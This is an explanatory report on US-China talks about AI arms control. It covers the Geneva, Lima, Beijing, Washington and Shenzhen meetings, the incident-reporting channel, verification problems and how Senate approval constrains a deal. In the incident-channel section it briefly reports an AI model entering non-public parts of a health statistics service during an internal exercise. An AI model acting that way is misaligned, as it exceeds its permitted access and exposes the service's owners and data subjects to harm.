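# Political incentives in US-China negotiations on AI arms control

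## What AI arms control is and who negotiates it

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the building, testing, deployment or use of a military capability. AI arms control applies this to artificial intelligence, covering both the software that armed forces use to find targets or advise commanders and the large general-purpose models that companies sell to the public. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their first official meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. They have since issued several joint commitments, but none has an announced way for either side to check the other's compliance.

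The standard definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. It includes every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it comes, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. It covers both a treaty that scraps missiles and a telephone line between two capitals, because agreeing to use the line is a form of cooperation.

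In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) define arms control for military AI more narrowly, as diplomatic frameworks that limit military applications dangerous to public safety, deterrence or the balance of power. Their leading example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed state of affairs in which countries hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. This example fits the definition badly because it is a form of deterrence and needs no agreement.

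Governments can sign the same agreement for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a historical essay, sorts these reasons into disarmament (fewer weapons, and a weaker lobby for them), stability (removing weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage (limiting the rival more than oneself). Schelling and Halperin belong to the stability camp. The naval treaties between the world wars are a clear example of seeking advantage, since the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs. According to the essay, the existence of talks does not prove that two states are becoming more cooperative. A proposal to limit AI can be both a sincere attempt to avoid disaster and an attempt to preserve a lead.

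### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. The difference matters a good deal for AI, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles illustrates the difference between monitoring and verification. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors used a radiation detector to tell them apart, because their warheads gave off different neutron signatures. Taking the reading was monitoring, and concluding from it that the treaty allowed a missile was verification.

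States constantly monitor rivals without their consent, and without any agreement between them, using satellites, sensors and interception, which arms controllers call national technical means. Verification checks compliance with an agreed rule, so it cannot begin until the parties have written one precise enough for violations to be identified. American and Chinese intelligence could therefore each know a great deal about the other country's military AI without having a rule to check it against.

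### Declarations, risk-reduction measures and verified limits

A declaration is a stated commitment with no agreed way of checking it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, rank this as the most significant result of the talks up to then. But the pledge leaves a lot unsettled. For example, an AI system might sort the incoming warnings, draft the options and recommend one, and an officer might have four minutes to approve it. A human would have decided, in a sense, but it is unclear whether this would honour the pledge, because the two governments published no definition of control.

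Calling for human control of AI suits both governments because neither has to name a system that its own armed forces would give up. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October 2026 that AI development should stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The next month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment in command of the technology, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

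A risk-reduction measure is a practical step that lowers the danger of misunderstanding without limiting capability. Hotlines are the usual example. The AI equivalent is the channel for reporting serious AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026. The channel will be of little use without rules, and Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had said which incidents would trigger it or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), lists much the same gaps: which events count, how quickly a side must report, what information it must share, and what follows if it fails to report. The last of these is the hard one, because a state that has lost control of a model has a reason to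 keep quiet until it knows how bad the damage is.

Fujimoto and Benz use an older name, confidence-building measures, for steps of this sort. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control proper, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and that confidence-building measures are the right tool for now. The Cold War gives that view some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and reached their first agreement limiting strategic missiles nine years later. But the hotline did not cause the missile agreement, and nothing obliges Washington and Beijing to go beyond confidence-building.

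A verified limit is a binding ceiling or ban with agreed means of detecting violations. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian nuclear forces, held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It expired in February 2026. The United States and China have no verified limit on AI. The possible limit that analysts discuss most is a ceiling on training runs.

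Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips process vast amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Engineers measure the size of a run in arithmetic operations, which is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, fifty thousand chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days, while five thousand would need 19 months.

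Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the threshold above which American developers had to report a training run to the government. That number was enough for a reporting rule, but an international ceiling would have to specify whether two runs of half the size, later merged, count as one, and whether further training of an existing model counts. The ceiling would also become outdated as better methods produced stronger models from the same number of operations, and it would not restrict how many copies of a finished model a state could run. Somebody would have to settle these issues before inspectors could check compliance.

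### Military use and model development

The human-control pledge and the training ceiling differ in what they restrain and in how they could be checked. The pledge restrains what armed forces do with AI. Limits of this type cover nuclear command (the people, procedures and communications that would carry a launch order) and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. These limits bind ministries and commanders, and in principle a government can comply by ordering its own officers to do so.

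A tighter rule on nuclear command would limit a programme that the Pentagon wants. Fujimoto and Benz report that Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, relies on AI to process incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions, and that one of its five lines of effort brings in nuclear command and communications. AI that advises commanders is therefore already close to the systems that the 2024 pledge concerns.

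A ceiling on developing powerful AI models would mainly restrict private companies, which build the leading models, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, count this among the main differences between the two technologies, because a firm racing its competitors may give the national interest less weight than a government would. The same model can write software for a bank and plan logistics for an army, and defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to use such models. An inspector could not cap the military part of a training run and leave the commercial part alone, so the limit would apply to the company's main product and to the data centre where it also serves ordinary customers.

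Kissinger and Allison also say that AI differs from weapons in being digital rather than physical, and in changing faster than diplomats can negotiate. They are right about the speed. The physical contrast is weaker for the largest models because training them takes buildings full of chips, which is a large part of why proposals for limits so often focus on compute.

American law would need to change too. When Camp and Bachman wrote in April 2025, the most developed federal framework for managing AI risk was a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Trump had revoked Biden's order. A president who promised China a ceiling on training runs might have no legal power to make companies comply.

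Much of what the two governments have discussed in 2026 belongs to neither category. Bessent said in May that the talks would seek practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported. Cooperation against terrorists and criminals restrains third parties and requires neither the United States nor China to give up any capability of its own, which makes it the easiest subject under discussion.

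### Who speaks for each side

On the American side, the White House decides what negotiators may offer. The Straits Times reported that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026 but said at the same meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. The Treasury runs the talks. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported in advance that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the delegation to the first official AI dialogue under Trump. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined him when the two teams met in New York on 20 September.

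This is an unusual arrangement for anything resembling arms control. In Geneva in 2024, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation. The State Department has the arms control bureau and experience writing such agreements. It also sponsored the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 55 states have endorsed and China has not. The Pentagon's objections carry weight because it would have to comply with any limit on military use. Congress sends no negotiators, but it controls funding and can legislate, and treaties require the Senate's consent.

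In China, the Communist Party leadership makes decisions and the ministries carry them out. Xi Jinping heads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says diplomacy between the two heads of state is irreplaceable in guiding the relationship and offers to implement what they agree. The foreign ministry supplies China's public language on AI governance and led the Chinese team in Geneva. Foreign Minister Wang Yi draws as much authority from his seat on the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen people, as from his ministry.

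Economic officials now do most of the bargaining. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team in New York. Two vice ministers, Li Chenggang of the commerce ministry, who leads China's trade negotiations, and Liao Min of the finance ministry, took part in the talks that prepared the May 2026 summit, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the commerce ministry describes the September exchange as the first AI dialogue held under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, which puts AI on the same agenda as tariffs. Technical agencies would have to turn any promise into definitions and rules. They include the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates public AI services, and the science and industry ministries.

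The PLA's talks with the US military are separate from the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results from the September summit, includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel as one of the eight items. A separate paragraph after the list says that the two militaries will conclude their own memorandum on crisis communication. Trade and finance officials can agree to exchange methods for testing commercial models, but a serious limit on autonomous weapons or nuclear command would need the involvement of the people who command those forces.

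### Treaties, executive agreements and leaders' statements

The legal form of an agreement, which is separate from its content, determines who has to approve the text and what a government must do to withdraw.

| Form | Approval in the United States | Approval in China | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature | Formal notice under the treaty's own terms, often six months |
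| Executive agreement | The president alone, or the president with a majority in both houses of Congress | The State Council (the cabinet), or the Standing Committee if the agreement is important | Formal notice, which a later president can give |
| Leaders' statement | The president | The top leadership | No formal step |

The Chinese column of the table matters less than it seems to, because the legislature ratifies what the Party leadership has already decided. In the United States, the forms of agreement differ greatly in how they are entered into. A president has less freedom over arms agreements than the table shows, because a statute requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that would limit American armaments in a militarily significant way.

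Treaties and other agreements differ less in how a president can leave them. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew it from the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. But leaving a treaty requires a notice period and a public withdrawal, which is politically damaging.

An AI agreement could have strong inspections but a weak legal footing, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. That deal set detailed limits and gave inspectors extensive access, but the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment that needed no ratification, and Trump abandoned it in 2018 by announcement.

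The September 2026 commitments on AI are leaders' statements, and each government published its own account of them. According to the White House fact sheet that Berkowitz describes, the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and to create an SI Dialogue. Xinhua's list includes a China-U.S. AI Dialogue but doesn't mention the new term. In a treaty, the two sides would have had to agree on one name before signing.

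## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

After most of their talks on AI, the two governments have published separate summaries, called readouts, and officials have said more in interviews. A promise in both readouts is firmer than one that a single official described on television. By that standard, the two sides have agreed to less than the headlines about their summits suggest.

### Geneva, May 2024

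American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI on 14 May 2024, following up an understanding that Biden and Xi had reached near San Francisco six months earlier. The talks left neither side anything to check, because they produced no joint statement, cooperation project or framework of rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

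The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". "Candid" usually signals disagreement, and the two sides disagreed on several points. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against US restrictions on their AI industry, including those on chips. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global rules. The Americans did not endorse this and preferred to speak of building consensus.

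Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the make-up of the delegations. Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who aimed to get the export controls lifted.

This account is right about who led each team, but the choice of delegates reflected the disagreement more than it caused the failure. Geopolitechs confirms that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led Beijing's team, instead of the officials who usually negotiate on technical AI governance. But the team also had support from technical agencies, namely the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning commission. Beijing put diplomats in charge because it saw the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much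 as it had used climate talks. Chinese engineers with the same instructions would still have complained about chips, and Washington would still have refused to trade chips for safety promises. Singer notes that Washington rejected that bargain in 2024 and thinks it should do so again.

After Trump returned to office in early 2025, the planned second round of talks never reached the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese academic account. For more than a year, the two governments' dealings over AI were mainly about chips.

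### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi made the human-control pledge at their last meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. Geopolitechs quotes the White House as saying that the two sides "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University attributes almost the same sentence to both presidents. Because the accounts agree on the wording, this is the best-documented promise about military AI in the record.

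The sentence is also very short. Geopolitechs reasonably takes it to mean that AI must not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. But the sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the software that detects an incoming attack, the plans that match warheads to targets, or orders to raise the alert level of missile forces.

The United States gave up nothing by agreeing. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. That policy is broader than the pledge because it covers the information reaching the president as well as the order itself.

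Neither side can check the other's compliance. Each can count the other's missile silos by satellite, but not see whether a person or a program would give the order to fire. To find out, it would have to examine its rival's command software and procedures, and neither government has offered to show its own.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's state visit to China on 13–15 May 2026 revived the talks. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, according to Geopolitechs, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan in interviews.

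Some news aggregators reported a signed pact, which the official statements do not support. The story seems to come from a CNBC interview during the summit, in which Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We're going to set up a protocol." He was describing something the governments intended to do, which would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries had agreed on any guardrails, he said they had talked about it, then turned to the American lead in AI. Asked whether some arrangement might follow, Trump said, "That could be," but added that guardrails were hard to propose between competitors.

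The two sides discussed a protocol in Beijing, but there is no good evidence that they agreed on one. Guo announced a dialogue but did not mention a protocol. On 25 May, Fudan University still described both the dialogue and the protocol as proposals, and said that neither government had fully disclosed the agenda.

Bessent's other remarks make a quick agreement on its contents seem unlikely. In comments to Reuters that Fudan University quotes, he said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then spread them around the world. Guo, by contrast, spoke of AI serving human civilisation and the common well-being of the international community, and a text that fit both descriptions would have to be vague.

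The visit also changed who conducted the talks. Bessent was already leading the economic negotiations, and American and Chinese trade officials had been discussing AI before the summit. According to Fudan University, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, had finished a term in March 2026 and moved to an advisory council. The Treasury may therefore have taken the lead as much because of a vacancy as because of any theory of how to negotiate about AI. The Treasury's lead also removed the mismatch that Singer describes, since economic officials now represented both sides, but it gave technical experts a less central role.

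### Washington, September 2026

The trade teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September, and Bessent used the preparatory meetings to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents, Berkowitz reported. Trump played down the chances of anything more, writing on the morning of 24 September that super intelligence would be a big topic with Xi, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark from a Bloomberg report. The remark fits poorly with Xi's call for AI safeguards and human control at the White House that day, reported in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

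The results came out as two documents. The White House released a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its list the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, and they match almost clause for clause:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
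| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The matching wording suggests that officials agreed on the sentences before each government inserted its own name for the technology. The phrase "next exchange" suggests that both sides counted the New York talks as the first session. The dialogue commits the two sides to exchanging views, which a government can do indefinitely without changing any policy.

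The channel has more practical potential, but the published texts cover it in one sentence. The governments still have not settled what counts as an incident or what a warning must contain. They also have not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

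These details matter because a warning depends on the judgment of several people. If an American company notices that one of its models has done something dangerous, it has to decide whether to tell Washington. An official there then decides whether to tell Beijing, where someone has to work out whether the message describes an accident, an attack or an attempt to disguise one.

AI companies might not report an incident to the US government, since Bessent said in May that their cooperation with it had all been voluntary. Washington, in turn, might not tell Beijing. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, and neither text specifies whether Washington should report an event like that. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries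 that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The 1963 agreement that created the Moscow hotline was a signed memorandum with an annex specifying the cable route and teleprinter equipment. It did not define an emergency either, but it had little need to, because the two leaders could judge for themselves when to use the line. An alert system that relies on companies and middle-ranking officials needs written thresholds so that people at lower levels know when to pass a message up.

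Once the channel exists, each government can test it by sending a message and waiting for a reply, but neither can tell from the channel alone whether the other has kept quiet about an incident.

The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs in the summit (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). But Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. Two days later the Chinese government called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Wang's argument depends on the working-level meetings taking place, and the first one due after the summit was the November session.

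### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before the leaders met again. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

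These are topics the United States wants to cover. According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the September agreement did not include pre-release testing or human authority over decisions. Bessent used the word "expect", and China has not publicly promised to contribute anything to such an exchange.

An exchange on testing could still be useful, and the request is modest enough that China might accept it. Singer proposed one in May. Under that plan, the two countries would compare how they organise red teams, groups of testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness before release. They would not reveal their techniques for extracting sensitive data from models, or any specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help someone cause harm.

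Singer thinks the conversation has become more realistic since Geneva because Chinese researchers now run their own tests. Shanghai AI Lab has evaluated models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results as similar to his company's. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even that.

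Each side's knowledge of the other would depend on what the other chose to share. A Chinese laboratory might explain how it tests its models, for example, without showing whether it tested a particular one or what it did with the results.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They also discussed trade, farm purchases, Iran, energy supplies and Taiwan, so they can't have spent much time on AI. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions again three days earlier.

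At the APEC meeting that day, Trump opposed any global regulation that might stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination on its risks, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and other outlets. Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the phrase meant. The fullest version of these remarks comes from an aggregator, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Reuters report, published as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), supports the general point that Trump said he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. This shared opinion does not commit either government to any action.

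Bessent made a more striking claim a day later, in another CNBC interview. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives two versions of the agreement in one sentence, first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and then that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, Bessent repeated the second, narrower version, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

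"Any military decisions" covers everything from ordering spare parts to choosing targets, while "major military actions" would let armed forces leave minor actions to AI alone. Bessent gave no test for telling minor actions from major ones. One drone that picks out and destroys a truck might be minor, but a thousand drones doing the same in one night would surely be major, even with identical software.

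The difference between the two wordings matters for warships. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. If those guns count as AI, the first version would seem to require a person to take part in each decision to fire, which would defeat their purpose. The second would probably permit automatic firing. The word "involved" also leaves a loophole, since a navy could say that the officer who switched the gun on was involved in everything it did afterwards.

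News reports carried both versions. Reuters opened with the broad version, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, stressed major strikes and noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

China's readout confirms neither wording. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also reports Trump calling for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but does not mention military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe a specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

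Xi's sentence closely resembles what he has said about AI in general for some time, and in the readout it is his recommendation rather than something the two leaders agreed. Xinhua does use the word "agreed" elsewhere in its report, about drawing up an action plan for the wider relationship. Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent described, and control over all AI arguably includes military AI, but the military understanding rests on an American official's account of a private conversation, so it is weaker than the Lima pledge.

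In Shenzhen that same day, the leaders approved a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that does not mention AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The last repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date. That point could easily have included a line about human control of nuclear weapons, which would have brought Russia into the 2024 pledge. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, The Korea Times reported.

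### The November session and the Miami summit

The SI Dialogue probably did not hold its planned November session. The governments had not announced a date as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes, and no report of a meeting had surfaced by early December. Chinese state media covered the trade teams' September discussion of AI within a day, so the lack of coverage probably means that the session was postponed. The governments may have met quietly, or they might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. But the two presidents spoke about AI for only a few minutes, and the September texts seemed to promise a working-level exchange.

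Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. As of 5 December, reporting on that meeting was mostly about trade. According to AsiaOne, the two leaders have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce, which Ng says expires on 10 January 2027. Neither source lists a new AI agreement among the expected results.

### The commitments by type

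None of the commitments so far is a verified limit. The table omits the protocol on non-state actors because there is no evidence that the two sides agreed to it.

| Commitment | Type | Who has confirmed it | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Declaration | Both | Nothing |
| Government dialogue on AI (May and September 2026) | Risk-reduction measure | Both | Whether sessions take place |
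| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Risk-reduction measure | Both | Whether the line works, but not whether every incident is reported |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Risk-reduction measure, if it happens | United States only, as an expectation | Only what the other side shares |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Declaration | United States only | Nothing |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Declaration | United States only | Nothing |

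## How approval at home limits American negotiators

So far, Presidents Biden and Trump have made the American commitments on AI without needing anyone else's approval. A verified limit would need wider consent, because Congress would probably have to vote on it, and companies and the armed forces would have to let inspectors in.

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains both with foreign counterparts and with the people at home who can block a deal. In Putnam's terms, a government's win-set is the set of agreements that could win approval at home. Two governments can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely.

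Putnam's concept of approval includes more than formal votes. If a government promises its creditors austerity and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, he counts the deal as rejected. An American AI company that fought inspections in court could likewise block an agreement that the Senate had approved.

Putnam built the model on a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus and Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. A minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. American negotiators even invited their counterparts to press the United States harder over oil imports. Officials who want compulsory safety testing of AI models could use a Chinese demand for it in the same way, though Trump's dislike of guardrails leaves them little opportunity to do so.

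People judging a deal compare it with having no deal, and the less they expect to lose without one, the fewer deals they will accept. Putnam therefore expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets, meaning that few deals could win approval at home. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) saw the same problem in nuclear diplomacy, where leaders of the main powers did not think failure to agree would do enough harm to worry about. Cold War leaders did not worry enough about that harm until the Cuban Missile Crisis.

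Americans disagree widely about how dangerous it would be to have no deal on AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. People who believe that estimate should be willing to accept very intrusive inspections, but those who think the danger is science fiction have little reason to accept any.

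### When a small win-set helps

A negotiator with a small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that would be approved at home, is less likely to get a deal but may get better terms. They can reject an offer on the grounds that it wouldn't be approved, which a negotiator who answers to nobody can't do. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. If Panama wanted a treaty, it had to offer terms those senators would accept.

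A negotiator can try to win concessions by pointing to demands at home, but this fails if those demands exceed what the other side can give. It can also make the other side doubt that the negotiator will deliver. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government breaks a promise because it could not win approval at home. For example, Carter signed the SALT II treaty on strategic missiles with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Beijing has to consider this risk, along with the chance that the next president will drop the agreement.

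### An example with inspections

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a ceiling for training runs and are arguing only about inspections, which would follow the same rules in both countries. We can rate how intrusive the inspections are on a scale from 0, meaning no inspections, to 10, meaning inspectors can go anywhere and copy anything.

The swing senators, whose votes would decide the matter, want at least 5, because they don't trust China to comply. American laboratories and the Pentagon tolerate at most 6. The American win-set therefore runs from 5 to 6. Beijing tolerates at most 3, so its win-set runs from 0 to 3. (These numbers are invented.)

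The two ranges don't overlap, so no deal is possible. A compromise at 4 would make things worse, since both the senators and Beijing would reject it. Even if the American laboratories and the Pentagon accepted 10, the American win-set would grow only to 5–10, which still excludes 3.

But the senators want assurance, meaning a good chance of catching a violation, while Beijing fears exposure, meaning the loss of secrets. The single scale implies that each gain in assurance brings an equal gain in exposure. Engineers might develop a method that gives the same assurance with half the exposure, such as a sealed device that reports how much computation a data centre has done but reveals nothing about the model.

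| Assurance | Exposure, old method | Who refuses | Exposure, new method | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Senators | 1.5 | Senators |
| 4 | 4 | Senators and Beijing | 2 | Senators |
| 5 | 5 | Beijing | 2.5 | Nobody |
| 6 | 6 | Beijing | 3 | Nobody |
| 7 | 7 | Beijing, laboratories and Pentagon | 3.5 | Beijing |

The new method makes possible any deal with an assurance level from 5 to 6. The senators need 5 points of assurance and Beijing will accept 3 points of exposure, so each point of assurance can add at most 0.6 points of exposure. A method that cut exposure by only a third would still not allow a deal.

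The new range also limits how much a small win-set can help American negotiators. If the senators raised their minimum from 5 to 6, the negotiators could truthfully refuse anything lower, and Beijing would have to accept 6 or go without a deal. But if the senators raised it to 7, Beijing would walk away.

A declaration avoids the problem. It has no inspections, which puts it at 0, a level Beijing accepts. The president can issue it without the Senate, so the senators' minimum of 5 does not apply.

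The example favors verified limits by assuming that everyone wants the ceiling itself and that the senators trust the new device. The senators might well prefer a simpler method that they understood.

### The Senate after the midterms

Democrats won control of the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take over in January 2027. The morning after the vote, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) reported that the party had gained seven seats, going from 47 to 54, with Alaska and Mississippi still too close to call. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI treaty, it would need 11 to 13 Republican votes to reach 67, two-thirds of a full Senate.

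An arms control treaty can win votes from both parties, as New START, the nuclear treaty with Russia, did in 2010 when 13 Republicans supported it. But Barack Obama delayed the vote until after that year's midterms, while the outgoing Senate was still sitting. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), the timing gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty, and it passed by four votes.

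The president could instead seek a majority in both houses, as Nixon did in 1972 for the deal that froze missile launchers. But as long as the Senate keeps the filibuster, ending debate there takes 60 votes. Based on the count the morning after the election, Democrats would need four to six Republican votes to reach 60.

These thresholds affect Putnam's argument that a divided country can be easier to make a deal with than a united one. Suppose that 45 senators want a ceiling on training runs but would rather have no deal than a ban on some autonomous weapons. Another 45 have the opposite view, and the last ten would accept either. Each proposal then has 55 supporters, so a negotiator who needed only a simple majority could agree to whichever one China preferred. But the Senate requires 60 or 67 votes, so neither would pass.

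Trade could bring in some of the missing votes. Putnam notes that an international deal can offer people at home something that domestic politics alone can't, such as jobs in export industries. Bessent negotiates over AI and trade together, so he could pair a limit on AI with Chinese purchases of farm goods, which might win over a senator from a farming state. That pairing would also expose him to the charge that he had traded away American security for farm exports.

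Hawks in both parties would probably criticize an AI arms control agreement with China. Weisiger found it hard to imagine any arms control agreement that a significant faction in Congress would not oppose. Members of both parties are suspicious of China on AI. In 2025, the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren backed a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China.

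Before the September 2026 summit, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel set out the hawks' case in the newsletter ChinaTalk. They argue that Beijing gives up little in direct talks, can use them to delay changes it dislikes, and has been slow to carry out earlier promises on trade and hacking. In 2015, for example, the two governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of" helping their own companies. The promise did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

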